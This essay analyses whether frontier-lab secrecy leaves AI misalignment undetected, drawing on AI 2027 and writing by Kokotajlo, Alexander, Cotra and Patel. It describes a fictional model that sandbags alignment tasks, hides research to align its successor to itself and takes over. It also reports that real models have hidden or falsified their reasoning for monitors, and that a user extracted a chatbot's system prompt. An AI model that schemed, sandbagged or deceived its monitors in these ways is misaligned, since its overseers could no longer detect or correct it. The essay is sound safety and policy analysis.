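# AI lab secrecy and undetected misalignment: the transparency argument from AI 2027

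## What Scott Alexander and AI 2027 say about secrecy

Frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that train the most capable AI models, keep a lot private. Their staff work with internal models, which have not been released to the public. The labs also guard their models' weights (the learned numbers that make up a model and let whoever has them run it) and their algorithmic secrets (the unpublished methods and know-how that make training more effective). Much of this is ordinary commercial practice, but it becomes a safety question because a model may be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or behaviour its developers did not intend. If only a handful of people are in a position to notice the misalignment, detecting it depends on them.

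One version of this worry comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), a forecast published on 3 April 2025 and written as a story, which describes month by month how a race to build superhuman AI might go. Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author, is a former OpenAI researcher who directs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, turned the team's material into a narrative. On 8 April he posted *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) on his blog, listing what he had learned from the work and warning that these were only his opinions, which the rest of the team might not share. Kokotajlo made a fuller case against secrecy later that month in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025).

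In his own short passage on the subject, Alexander argues that secrecy would leave few people to check whether an AI system is misaligned. He does not argue that secrecy makes the system misaligned.

### Why safety would rest on a few insiders

The argument depends on how quickly AI improves. An intelligence explosion is a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems that do AI research. Alexander expects one to reach superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) in about a year. He estimates that half of AI progress since 2020 came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power. If AI systems then speed up the work on algorithms tenfold, overall progress becomes about five times faster, even with no new chips.

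Sceptics reply that research on algorithms also needs computing power, because researchers have to run experiments. Alexander grants that this is partly right. But when the team asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with many AI helpers and the same computing power, most said somewhat faster, and Alexander thinks such gains would compound. Those answers are weak support for a figure like one year, and Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty. They find it plausible that the main stretch, which fills 2027 in their story, could go up to five times slower or faster. At the slow end it would last about five years, long enough to pass a law.

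If the intelligence explosion does take a year, several outside checks would fail. Legislation and grassroots campaigns would come too late. Labs would probably release few new models during the explosion because they would rather spend the resources on going faster, so the public would be judging AI by old products. Open-source models, which anyone can download and study, would be too far behind to show what the labs had. In April 2025 Alexander put the leading labs a year or two ahead of them, so by the time a lab's best model passed human level, the best open one would be only somewhat better than the models of 2025. Governments might widen the gap by pressing companies such as Meta and DeepSeek to hold back models that could help hackers. If open models were only a few months behind, this part of the argument would be weaker, unless the labs' internal models had also pulled further ahead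 of their public ones.

Safety would then depend on how much the company's leaders prioritised it, how skilled the alignment team was (the researchers who try to make the models behave as intended), and how loudly ordinary employees would object if the company seemed to be acting irresponsibly. Alexander says national security officials could object too, but he doesn't expect them to. He took his heading for this passage from Buck Shlegeris's *Ten people on the inside* (2025), a post about what a few safety-minded employees could achieve at a careless AI company. Shlegeris thought they could reduce the risk substantially.

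Alexander concludes from this that perhaps safety-minded people should join AI companies, although some campaigners want them to quit. He cautions that he had not checked this idea with people who know more. He also thinks that involving anybody beyond the ten would help a lot. His example is the safety case, a written argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. If labs published these, by choice or because they had to, the number of people looking at their plans would go "from tens to hundreds".

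He gives no calculation for those numbers, and they count readers, who may not all have something useful to add. His argument requires only that some outsider might spot a flaw that a few busy insiders had missed, and that the outsider would have time to do so. The time requirement is a problem for Alexander, because the speed that rules out legislation would also leave the hundreds of readers only weeks to find a flaw and persuade the lab to act on it.

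### How the story goes

AI 2027 follows a fictional American lab, OpenBrain, with a Chinese rival called DeepCent close behind. In January 2027 OpenBrain has an internal model, Agent-2, that triples the pace of its work on algorithms. The safety team finds that if Agent-2 escaped, it might be able to copy itself onto other servers and evade detection. OpenBrain gives this danger as its reason for not releasing the model. AI 2027 puts the word "responsibly" in scare quotes when describing the decision, and adds that the company really wants Agent-2 for its own research.

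Only 200 OpenBrain staff and 50 US officials know what Agent-2 can do, along with some Chinese spies, who help to steal the weights in February. Of the 200 staff, 140 work on making the models more capable and 10 work on alignment. Britain's AI Security Institute had an agreement to see models before deployment, but OpenBrain counts only release to outsiders as deployment, so the institute doesn't know about Agent-2. In May the US government demands security clearances for everyone on the project. Some employees who sympathise with AI safety are removed from the project or fired, for fear that they might become whistleblowers.

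In July, OpenBrain lets outside evaluators test Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of its next model, a week before releasing it, but keeps the full Agent-3 in-house. One evaluator shows that, with some extra training, Agent-3-mini can guide amateurs through designing a bioweapon.

Agent-4 arrives in September and is better at AI research than any human. It is misaligned, which AI 2027 attributes to its training. OpenBrain has a model spec, a document that states how it wants the model to behave, but most of the training rewards success at hard tasks and only a small part is meant to make the model honest. Outside a narrow range of checkable questions, the training process cannot distinguish honest claims from claims that only look honest, so Agent-4 ends up with whatever goals scored best in training.

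Alexander gave a simpler example of the same failure in *2027 Intelligence Explosion* (2025), podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's interview with him and Kokotajlo on the day of the launch. If human raters reward answers with good sources but never check whether the sources exist, training teaches the model to invent them. Making the model more intelligent will not fix this, because the raters rewarded invented sources.

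The first warning signs come from Agent-3, which tests Agent-4. It finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, which is odd unless the model had been holding back. Probes that read the model's internal activity also pick up thoughts of deception and AI takeover during unrelated work. The human alignment researchers circulate a memo about these findings, and the safety team asks the company to shelve Agent-4 and return to Agent-3. Leadership hesitates because DeepCent is only two months behind and the evidence is circumstantial. AI 2027 concedes in an appendix that the probes also give false positives and that, as far as OpenBrain knows, all of the red flags could be false. The people who want to continue with Agent-4 therefore have a real argument at this point, although they turn out to be wrong.

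In October a whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and the White House sets up a committee of company and government representatives to oversee OpenBrain. AI 2027 then splits into two endings. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs without solving the problem. About ten alignment researchers remain in the silo, facing 300,000 copies of Agent-4, and the company keeps ignoring the researchers' memos. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves Agent-4, and in 2030 the AI systems kill almost everyone.

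### What outside researchers change in the slowdown ending

In the other ending, the same committee votes 6–4 to slow down after the same leak. Two members voting differently would be enough to change the outcome. AI 2027 attributes the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment.

OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 coordinate. It then vets several dozen outside alignment researchers and brings them into the project. AI 2027 estimates that this quintuples the available expertise and reduces groupthink. The larger team isolates frozen versions of Agent-4 from successive weeks and asks each one the same questions about its past research. All of them claim that the work is too complicated for humans to follow. The team includes experts in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, who press for details,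 and the copies, unable to coordinate, contradict one another. Using a lie detector built from Agent-4's earlier lies, the team establishes that Agent-4 had largely solved interpretability and concealed this so that it could align its successor to itself. OpenBrain shuts it down. According to a footnote, this was enough evidence to convince OpenBrain's leadership, and most people would have needed far less.

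The new researchers help prove what had been only a suspicion, and they also help fix the misalignment. The next model, Safer-1, is still misaligned, but it reasons in English that the team can read. By January 2028, hundreds of alignment researchers have joined, and they use Safer-1 as a testbed to develop a training method that produces an aligned model, Safer-2.

This supports Alexander's proposal less than it may seem to. The outsiders in the story join a project that stays secret instead of reading a published safety case, which is closer to hiring than to publication. They also arrive at the same time as a slowdown, the locked memory and the new lie detector, so a reader cannot tell how much they contributed to the success. And having more experts doesn't by itself settle technical disputes. AI 2027 describes alignment as a young field in which a company can nearly always find at least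 one expert to call a given method safe. In the same ending, DeepCent has hundreds of experts offering strategies and picks one that seems fine to everyone in the room, but its AI turns out misaligned.

Kokotajlo and colleagues say that they do not recommend the slowdown ending and that it rests on optimistic technical assumptions. Kokotajlo and others have since written a policy roadmap, AI 2040, which he discussed on a Lawfare podcast. The roadmap's transparency plan goes much further and would open almost all algorithmic secrets, experiments and training runs to the public immediately.

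### Causing misalignment, hiding it, and failing to act on it

Blaming secrecy for misaligned AI could mean that secrecy causes the misalignment, hides it, or stops people from acting on it after someone finds it. The scenario bears on each of these claims differently.

Secrecy does not cause Agent-4's misalignment. An entirely open lab that trained its model on the same rewards would have got the same result. But secrecy might delay a fix, because the training method that finally works comes from a much larger team.

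In AI 2027, the public, Congress and America's allies know nothing about the problem until the leak, but the alignment researchers inside the silo, only about ten people, know or at least strongly suspect. AI 2027 says in a footnote that it is "very plausible" that nobody would have caught such scheming, because Agent-4 is already somewhat better than humans at the relevant work and because it is unclear how much effort or expertise a real lab would devote to looking. If nobody inside had caught it, the case for having more people look for misalignment would be stronger, though a model able to fool the insiders might fool the newcomers as well.

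In AI 2027's race ending, the failure is in the response to evidence of misalignment. Before October, secrecy contributes to this failure because nobody outside the silo can put pressure on the company. After the leak, the whole world knows about the memo, but six committee members still vote to continue because the evidence is inconclusive and a rival, DeepCent, is two months behind. Outside researchers could help with the evidence but could do little about DeepCent.

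The scenario is not evidence that real labs would behave this way, because its authors chose each turn of the plot. It can still illustrate a mechanism in enough detail for readers to look for the weak link. The authors picked one of several hypotheses about what goals such an AI would develop. They wrote the race ending first, which they considered more plausible, and then looked for a path from the same starting point that would leave humans in control. The *AI 2027* website mentions about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from over 100 people, which is a serious effort to make the scenario plausible but well short of a test. According to a note from November 2025, 2027 was the authors' single most likely year for human-level AI when they published, and their median estimates were somewhat later. They also disagreed widely about the risk. In Patel's interview, Kokotajlo put the chance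 of catastrophe at about 70%, and Alexander put it at about 20%.

### Alexander's doubt about published safety cases

Alexander was more guarded about safety cases in that interview than in the post he published five days later. He was comfortable with legal protection for whistleblowers, since in the story the government pays attention to misalignment only because of a whistleblower. He was "not as sure" about requiring every lab to publish its safety case. He expected that labs would "kind of fake it" and publish a version other than the one they relied on. He still thought the rule could help, because independent researchers could announce that they were unconvinced, and the embarrassment might push the lab to do better.

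The doubt is more damaging than he suggests, because hundreds of people reading the wrong document would not be checking the lab's plans at all. An outside reader can find a bad argument in a safety case, but cannot tell whether the lab believes the argument or what evidence it left out. Somebody has to see the internal version too in order to check those things.

Alexander's own example of transparency that worked avoids this difficulty. He told Patel that a user got Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, to reveal its standing instructions, which included one not to say anything bad about Musk. After an outcry, xAI called this a mistake and said it would remove the line. The user had extracted the text that the chatbot was actually running on, so there was no need to worry that xAI was using a different version. In *Make The Prompt Public*, Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project asks companies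 to publish such prompts and their model specs, and notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have more or less released their specs already. Outsiders can at least compare a published spec with how the released model behaves, but they can't check a safety case this way when it covers an internal model they cannot use.

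## The case for letting outsiders examine internal models

In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, Kokotajlo argues for several steps that Alexander passes over. By AGI (artificial general intelligence), he means an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task, and he thinks there is a good chance that somebody will train one before the decade ends. He predicts that if a lab does so in secret, the most likely result is a misaligned AI that the people in charge believe to be aligned.

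### Why a misaligned AI might pass as aligned

Kokotajlo starts from the delay between when a lab builds a frontier capability and when it announces it, which he guessed in 2025 was typically three to nine months. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to wait longer, because they will fear a public backlash, harder racing by rivals, and a government shutdown. He also expects secrecy to be easier than it used to be, because an AGI can do much of the research on its own successor, whereas a secret project such as Google's Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, needed many engineers. He makes one exception for an AI that has to learn from millions of conversations with customers, which a lab could hardly hide.

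A few dozen people would then have to make the AI trustworthy and judge whether they had succeeded. A similarly small group of company leaders and White House officials would read their reports and decide which worries to take seriously. One decision Kokotajlo describes is whether to redesign the system in a way that might let researchers read its high-level thoughts. The redesign would take a lot of time and money and produce a weaker model, and nobody would be sure that it worked. He expects the White House to consult few outside experts on such decisions, since each one could leak information.

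These people would have a motive to believe that the AI was aligned. They approved the alignment methods, so if it turned out to be misaligned, they would have to accept that they had taken an enormous risk. Kokotajlo supposes only that they would lean towards the comfortable reading of unclear evidence, not that they would lie. This is his guess about how people behave under pressure, and he offers no study to support it.

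His last premise is that some alignment failures lead an AI to stop people from noticing and fixing them. Developers can notice and correct a model that misunderstands an instruction, but if a model conceals its goals, they don't know there is anything to fix. One such failure could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than its overseers and has wide permissions inside the company. Kokotajlo expects at least a few in a hurried and largely automated project. He points out that SpaceX's Starship rockets kept blowing up, even though the engineers had the laws of physics and detailed simulations to work from and learned from each explosion. AI developers have no comparable laws connecting training to the goals a model ends up with, and they cannot reliably measure those goals afterwards.

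His argument depends heavily on "at least a few", and he has no data for it. In a footnote he sorts misalignment into five types and gives percentages for them, but the numbering doesn't match his list and the percentages add up to 95%. The types are still useful for thinking about access. An AI might pursue exactly the goals its developers intended and still do harm because they hadn't foreseen the effects. An outsider might notice that problem just by reading the model spec, but finding a goal the developers never wanted requires studying the model itself.

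Kokotajlo's second objection to secrecy is that, even if the AI were aligned, the same small group would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

### Why he gave up on a careful leader

Kokotajlo used to favour secrecy. In his interview with Patel, he said that he and others in AI safety had planned for a responsible lab to reach AGI first, then stop and use its lead to make the AI safe. Publishing research would help competitors catch up and leave less time for this work.

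He no longer expects the lab to stop. He thinks that even with a lead of three or six months, it would by default carry on without seriously changing its focus. He bases this on what people at the companies say they will do. Many of them think that the models already look fine and that their colleagues are fixing the remaining problems. Others are more worried but expect to solve problems as they go, without slowing down much. He has some first-hand knowledge from his time at OpenAI, though this is still one former employee's impression. If he is right, secrecy still means that few people check the AI, but it no longer provides the benefit that justified it.

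He also changed his mind about rivals, and now thinks they will race about as hard as they can whatever the leader announces. He decided, too, that he had oversimplified openness by treating publication of the weights as the only alternative to a secret project. He now wants the public to know what the latest systems can do, and scientists to study the models and criticise the safety case, without terrorists getting the weights.

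Events in 2026 count partly against his pessimism. Ajeya Cotra noted in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that after a series of incidents involving misaligned models, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down reinforcement learning, the part of training that rewards models for succeeding at tasks. So labs will sometimes give up speed for safety. But people outside the labs knew about these incidents, so the slowdowns are weak evidence of how a lab would handle a problem that only its own staff had seen.

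### What he would open up

Kokotajlo would begin by asking chief executives to promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Voluntary commitments and government rules would then make the promise hard to break unnoticed:

- Once its models reached certain benchmark scores, a lab would post a public leaderboard showing its best internal results on every capability of interest.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers would get access to every model still in use inside the lab. They could send the model questions and tasks but not download it, and the lab would monitor them heavily.
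- The lab would publish a safety case, keep it up to date and invite comments.
- Employees could criticise the safety case in public without clearing their posts with the company.

He expects this to bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to the problem. Ten thousand researchers would outnumber three dozen insiders by almost 300 to one, although most of the researchers would have other work to do. He gave Patel smaller numbers, contrasting ten alignment experts inside the leading company's silo with 100 or 500 spread over several companies and nonprofits, all communicating with one another. Part of the gain would come from existing results, because the labs' alignment teams were sharing only some of their work. Academics could also run small experiments on their own computers to check the assumptions in a safety case.

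Letting employees speak freely is the least burdensome item on the list, and it partly addresses Alexander's worry about faked safety cases, because an employee who has seen the internal version can say that the published one differs. *Focus transparency on risk reports, not safety cases* recommends a different document. A risk report would compile the evidence about current and near-future danger at the company and discuss the biggest problems with how the company handles that danger, rather than argue that a system is safe enough.

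Kokotajlo concedes that his measures would let some bad actors learn things sooner. He also concedes that the same small group would still make the decisions, although more people would take part in the debate beforehand. He is less sure of these particular policies than of his diagnosis.

He recommends four milder proposals as well, which he and the policy analyst Dean Ball had published in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024). They wrote it soon after California's governor vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill on which the two had disagreed. Under their proposals, labs would have to:

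- tell the public about major new capabilities while a model is still in development, anonymously if need be
- disclose the goals they train a model towards, or its model spec
- publish their safety cases
- protect whistleblowers

Anonymous disclosure would let the public learn that a capability exists without telling rivals which lab has it. None of the four measures gives outsiders access to the model itself.

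### How much more would a larger group find?

An example with invented numbers shows what extra reviewers add. Suppose a model has one serious flaw and each reviewer, working independently, has a 1% chance of spotting it. The chance that all *n* reviewers miss it is 0.99ⁿ, so the chance that at least one finds it is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If 40% of serious flaws are invisible to every available method, the chance of finding the flaw is only 60% as high.

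| Independent reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw if all flaws are detectable | Chance if 40% of flaws are invisible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 | 63% | 38% |
| 500 | 99% | 60% |

Going from 10 reviewers to 100 makes a large difference in both columns, which supports Alexander and Kokotajlo. But when some flaws are invisible, no number of reviewers can exceed 60%, so Kokotajlo's 10,000 would do no better than 500. Only better methods can raise that limit. Kokotajlo hopes outsiders will develop some, since he wants them to use the latest models for alignment research as well as inspect them.

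The reviewers also have to be independent. If 500 people read the same safety case and learned their methods from the same papers, they will tend to miss the same things. If they catch only as much as 50 independent reviewers would, the 99% in the table drops to about 40%. A lab would therefore gain more from people with unusual training and no stake in the company than from hundreds who think like its own staff.

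Deeper access can make up for having fewer reviewers. Ten reviewers with a 10% chance each would find a detectable flaw 65% of the time, slightly more often than 100 reviewers with a 1% chance each. A researcher who can look inside the model, or compare it with earlier versions, might well have ten times the chance of someone who can only send it questions. Someone who has only the safety case may have almost no chance of discovering a hidden goal. Labs are relying on deep access when they admit embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside the company with access close to an employee's.

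The calculation leaves out false alarms. If each reviewer also had a 1% chance of reporting a flaw that wasn't there, 500 reviewers would produce five such reports on average, and someone inside the lab would have to distinguish them from the real one. Fear of a false alarm also makes the lab's leaders hesitate in AI 2027.

### Publishing the evidence as well as the verdict

By September 2026, people in the industry were discussing how outside groups might verify labs' claims about safety. Cotra, who works at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, thinks this is premature because the claims are too vague to confirm or refute. No settled method exists for measuring whether a model might try to undermine human control. Labs report scores on alignment benchmarks, but a good score may only mean that training taught the model to do well on the benchmark.

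She would rather have outside investigators work as scientists do, forming hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them. She also wants them to aim for what she calls evidence transparency, which means publishing their conclusions with as much of the supporting evidence as possible. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators weren't lying, but they could judge for themselves what the findings meant.

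Cotra expects three benefits. First, labs would learn from one another. Competitors find it socially and legally difficult to exchange details in private, so their researchers read each other's public reports, which seldom contain enough detail to copy a technique. Scientists outside the labs could also take a real part in setting safety standards. A catastrophe would harm them too, but they would gain much less than lab employees from going faster. Finally, outsiders could judge the evaluators. If evaluators have to show their evidence and methods, a lab will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly one.

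This gives outsiders less access than Kokotajlo would. His 10,000 researchers would experiment on the model, while most of Cotra's readers would review evidence collected by a few investigators. Those readers would all miss any flaw that left no trace in the published evidence. The evidence will also have gaps. Cotra expects redactions and limited staff time to rule out perfect transparency. When METR investigated an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face, it published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code.

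AI 2040, the roadmap from Kokotajlo's group, goes further than either. As Cotra explained in *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026), it would let anyone run any experiment that an AI researcher could run. Readers could test claims themselves. But the plan depends on an arms control deal between the United States and China.

### Making labs wait until the public has the model

Outside review also takes time, and a fast intelligence explosion would leave little. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has proposed a rule that would provide some time for review, although he designed it to limit the speed of AI progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he outlines legislation that includes a curb on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to build better ones. A lab that had trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait, perhaps 60 to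 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models. A government agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic has committed to trying a 14-day version.

The wait would delay AI progress only modestly, because researchers would carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would push back the full automation of AI research by about two months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. Both estimates come from the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

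*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes that a lab spend a waiting period running safety tests on a model before deploying it internally. The wait does not in itself let anyone new examine the model. But before it began, the lab would file a hash, a short fingerprint of the exact weights, with an auditor, who could then check that the model the lab tested was the one it went on to use.

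Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, would give everyone access to the labs' internal models. He accepts Amodei's waiting period but adds that no lab could use a model to build its successor until the public had been able to use that model for at least 90 days. The week before, Brinton had suggested a similar rule in *If it's not safe for the public*: labs could use only publicly released models for internal research.

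Like Alexander, Patel expects labs to put research ahead of releases, so that their best internal models pull further ahead of the public ones. A release requires misuse filters, legal work and training in skills that the lab's own researchers don't need. If each release also threatens more jobs, it may provoke the government. Income from customers matters less to a company that expects to earn far more by reaching superintelligence first. According to a leaked letter from the investment fund Situational Awareness, which Patel cites, Anthropic's own use made up about a third of all use of its Claude models, compared with less than 10% in the first half of 2026. Patel's rule would change the incentive, because a lab could not use its best model to develop the next one without releasing it.

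One reply is that some models are too dangerous to release. In November 2026, Madison Mills reported in Axios that some of the labs' own staff believed this (*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Patel answers that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor. He compares the lab to someone who thinks a dog is too dangerous for the park but leaves it at home alone with a baby. If a lab's monitoring can't catch the model helping a stranger make a bioweapon, he argues, the lab has no grounds to trust it to catch copies of the model tampering with the next model's training data. A mistake there would be worse, because the next model will be more capable.

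This is persuasive if the fear is that the lab cannot control its model, but less so if the fear is malicious users, since the lab's own researchers are not trying to make weapons. Patel makes some allowance for misuse. Labs could take time to build the safeguards they need before a release, and the public version might refuse to do frontier AI research, to keep foreign rivals from using it for that during the wait.

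However, the second allowance weakens the test. AdamYedidia (2026), in *Dwarkesh on public model release*, found Patel's case very convincing overall but doubted that a trouble-free public release would show a model to be safe for AI research. That doubt is reasonable if the public version refuses to do such research. Ninety days of public use could reveal a lot about the model's honesty and general behaviour, but users would never see it do the work that worries Patel most.

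## The case for keeping internal models secret

A lab has four main reasons to keep an internal model secret. Someone could steal the weights, competitors could learn from what the lab discloses, outside users could misuse the model, and a careful lab could lose the lead that would let it slow down. Addressing one of these concerns may not address the others.

### Theft

A thief who has a model's weights can strip out its safeguards, and the lab has no way to monitor or recall the copy. In his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner described the worst case as one in which China steals a model that can do AI research just before an intelligence explosion and starts its own. In this scenario, both countries then take enormous risks to win.

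Dean (2025) gives the reasoning behind the theft of Agent-2 in AI 2027 in *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario. He uses a five-level scale from RAND, a research organisation, which rates labs by the attackers they have a 95% chance of stopping from stealing the model weights in under two months. A lab at level 1 can stop amateurs who spend up to $1,000. A lab at level 5 can stop one of the world's most capable states, spending up to $1 billion and using about 1,000 people. Dean put OpenAI and Anthropic at level 2 in December 2024, partly because about 1,000 employees could interact with the weights in their daily work. He expects moving from level 3 to level 5 to take about a year, even as a top government priority.

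Every insider is also a possible spy. Dean assumes that 0.5% of key staff initially leak to the other side, roughly the rate among the top 1,000 people on the Manhattan Project, and that the rate peaks at 1% in 2026. The formula for the chance that at least one reviewer finds a flaw also gives the chance that at least one insider is a spy. At a rate of 1%, that chance is 87% for a staff of 200 and 63% for a staff of 100. Giving one more person full access therefore raises both the chance of finding a flaw and the chance of a leak.

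Kokotajlo replies that outsiders can study a model without holding its weights. At Dean's starting rate, 10,000 outside researchers would include 50 spies, but the spies could only send the model questions while the lab watched. This answers the worry about theft well when researchers only question the model. It is weaker when they look inside the model or retrain it, because they would work much closer to the weights and would probably have to use the lab's own machines. Hiding a model from the public doesn't prevent theft either. In AI 2027, China steals Agent-2 even though OpenBrain has told almost nobody about it.

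### Help for competitors

Outsiders can learn things that help a rival without access to the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a RAND study by Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (July 2026), examines how labs might protect their algorithmic secrets. Drawing on 20 experts and a literature review, it lists 44 ways an adversary could obtain them. The experts rated the human routes, such as employees talking too freely, as highly feasible even for weak attackers.

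Some of the most valuable secrets are also the easiest to pass on. Participants said that an idea like the attention mechanism, which underlies today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Dean estimates that a thief would need to smuggle out only about 1 kilobyte a month to keep up with a lab's main secrets, compared with 2 terabytes for the weights. (He calls this a million times less, but his figures make it two billion.)

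A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model at once, but stolen methods can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, as long as the thief has the chips, data and engineers to use them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a year of progress has roughly the same effect as tripling the available computing power.

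The main remedy Brass-Gershovich and colleagues propose is compartmentalisation, which means each employee sees only what the job requires. At the two highest levels of protection, a lab would also need isolated facilities and restrictions on researchers' travel and communication. These measures make misalignment harder to find, because someone judging a model may need to know how all the parts of its training fit together. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues take no position on which secrets deserve this protection.

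One reader who commented on *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* expected Kokotajlo's measures to speed up other companies a lot, even though they do not include publishing training methods. Published results would point rivals to the right research and help them attract very large investments. Rivals could also distil the model by training their own on its outputs. Anthropic says large-scale distillation is part of how Chinese labs have stayed close to American ones.

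Another commenter replied that this explains why no company wants to disclose alone, but that a rule covering every company is a separate matter. They questioned whether an American lab would spend more on safety if its American rivals were further behind, and whether that would outweigh the benefit of involving people outside the AI companies. They also suspected that the industry and its investors mostly know what the labs have, while the public can dismiss it as hype. A further comment raised the possibility that information should flow from reckless companies to careful ones but not back. It gave a 2–20% chance that public pressure would reduce safety spending overall, but still said that transparency would probably increase it. Nobody in the exchange estimated the size of the speed-up, although the first commenter had suggested that this might be the crux.

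In a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong and colleagues, a larger lead can let the leading competitor give up more capability for safety. Each competitor has a capability *x* and gives up an amount *s* for safety, leaving a performance of *x* − *s*. The best performer wins, and its AI causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. Suppose the leader's capability is 0.9, the rival's is 0.5, and both regard losing as no better than a disaster. The rival gives up nothing for safety. A leader who knows all this can give up almost 0.4 and still win, so the chance of disaster is about 60%. If the rival's capability were 0.8, the leader could give up only about 0.1, and the chance of disaster would be about 90%.

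*Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022) shows that learning a rival's capability can make a race safer or more dangerous. Competitors compete less when they discover that they are far apart, but cut corners on safety when they discover that they are close. Armstrong and colleagues had found openness more dangerous when rivalry was strong, but in their model even the smallest advantage decides the race. Emery and colleagues add luck to the model and find that openness about capabilities is then often safer. Their paper is a draft that models two idealised players, and it does not cover disclosing methods. But it suggests that Kokotajlo's public leaderboard would be riskiest when two labs are almost level and each expects the winner to take everything.

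### Do rivals already know?

Kokotajlo doubts that disclosure would make much difference, because he thinks rivals are racing about as hard as they can and China's spies will learn the secrets anyway. He gives the example of the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress partly for fear of losing their funding, yet Stalin knew more about it than Congress did. He adds that a safety case would mostly reveal things China already knew or that wouldn't help it go faster.

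The Manhattan Project shows that secrecy can keep information from a country's own legislators while failing to keep it from a hostile state. The example is less relevant to competition between American companies. As the first commenter pointed out, they probably don't spy on one another as well as the Soviet Union spied on the project, so a published result could tell them something they didn't already know. Even with its spying, the Soviet Union did not test a bomb until 1949, four years after the United States.

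Aschenbrenner draws the opposite lesson from an earlier part of the same history. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged his colleagues to stop publishing on nuclear fission so that Nazi Germany could not use their results. In late 1940 Enrico Fermi's measurements suggested that graphite would work in a reactor, and the Americans kept this secret. German physicists wrongly ruled graphite out and relied on heavy water, which was scarce. Secrecy worked against Germany, which had not infiltrated the American project, but it failed to stop Soviet spies inside the project from passing on its secrets.

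But secrecy between rivals can make a race more reckless. Emery and colleagues suggest that the Americans put developing the atomic bomb ahead of safety partly because they did not know how far Germany had got. Until after the first test, some of the physicists still feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

Kokotajlo's comparison with Congress supports telling overseers more than it supports telling the public. The project's leaders could have briefed more members of Congress without publishing anything, and a lab can give information to a regulator in confidence.

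### Misuse

A lab may also want to keep a model away from people who would use it to hack computers or make biological weapons. The Axios report that some staff think certain models are too dangerous to release seems at first to support this. More than two dozen sources told Mills that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use, and even whether to train new ones.

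However, the sources mostly described difficulty controlling the models. They said the models had been hard or impossible to contain in internal tests, and that the most advanced ones had sometimes hidden their reasoning or written a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them. Keeping these models inside the company would leave that problem unsolved, and an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The sources are anonymous and the article gives no test results, so readers can't judge how bad the failures were, though outside researchers could if they had access to the models.

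The risk of misuse remains, but monitored access for chosen researchers is much less dangerous than public release. The commenter who worried about faster rivals also raised misuse, noting that labs do not share "helpful-only" models, which lack the training to refuse harmful requests, with academics. A safety researcher trying to get dangerous help from such a model looks much like a criminal doing the same. The reply was that a lab could filter the conversations and that there would be only 10,000 users. The commenter then agreed that good monitoring was possible if each researcher had a small quota and people, with help from AI, audited about 0.1% of the transcripts.

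If each of the 10,000 held 100 conversations a month, the auditors would have 1,000 transcripts to read, which a small team could manage. But a random sample of 1,000 would miss any given abuse 99.9% of the time, so the plan relies on AI to pick out the suspicious conversations.

### Time for a careful lab to slow down

Kokotajlo's old plan, in which a careful lab uses its lead to work on safety, depends on the length of that lead. Aschenbrenner argued in 2024 that one to two years would leave a reasonable margin, but one to two months would leave none. He expected American labs to leak key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months unless they tightened security. He thought they should do so even if it slowed them by 10%, because otherwise rivals would steal everything and erase the lead. More recently, Anthropic has argued that a secure American lead also offers the best chance of successfully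 engaging China on AI safety.

Secrecy can't protect a lead from rivals who make the same discoveries themselves. According to RAND, the Chinese lab DeepSeek matched leading American models on several benchmarks with about a tenth of the computing power, at least partly through algorithmic innovations. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that some innovations give a company an advantage for only a few weeks. Better security may also intensify the race. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a short forum post, points out that if nobody can steal the winner's model, winning becomes more valuable and losing becomes worse. This is a poor reason to leave weights unguarded, but it means security alone won't make a race less intense.

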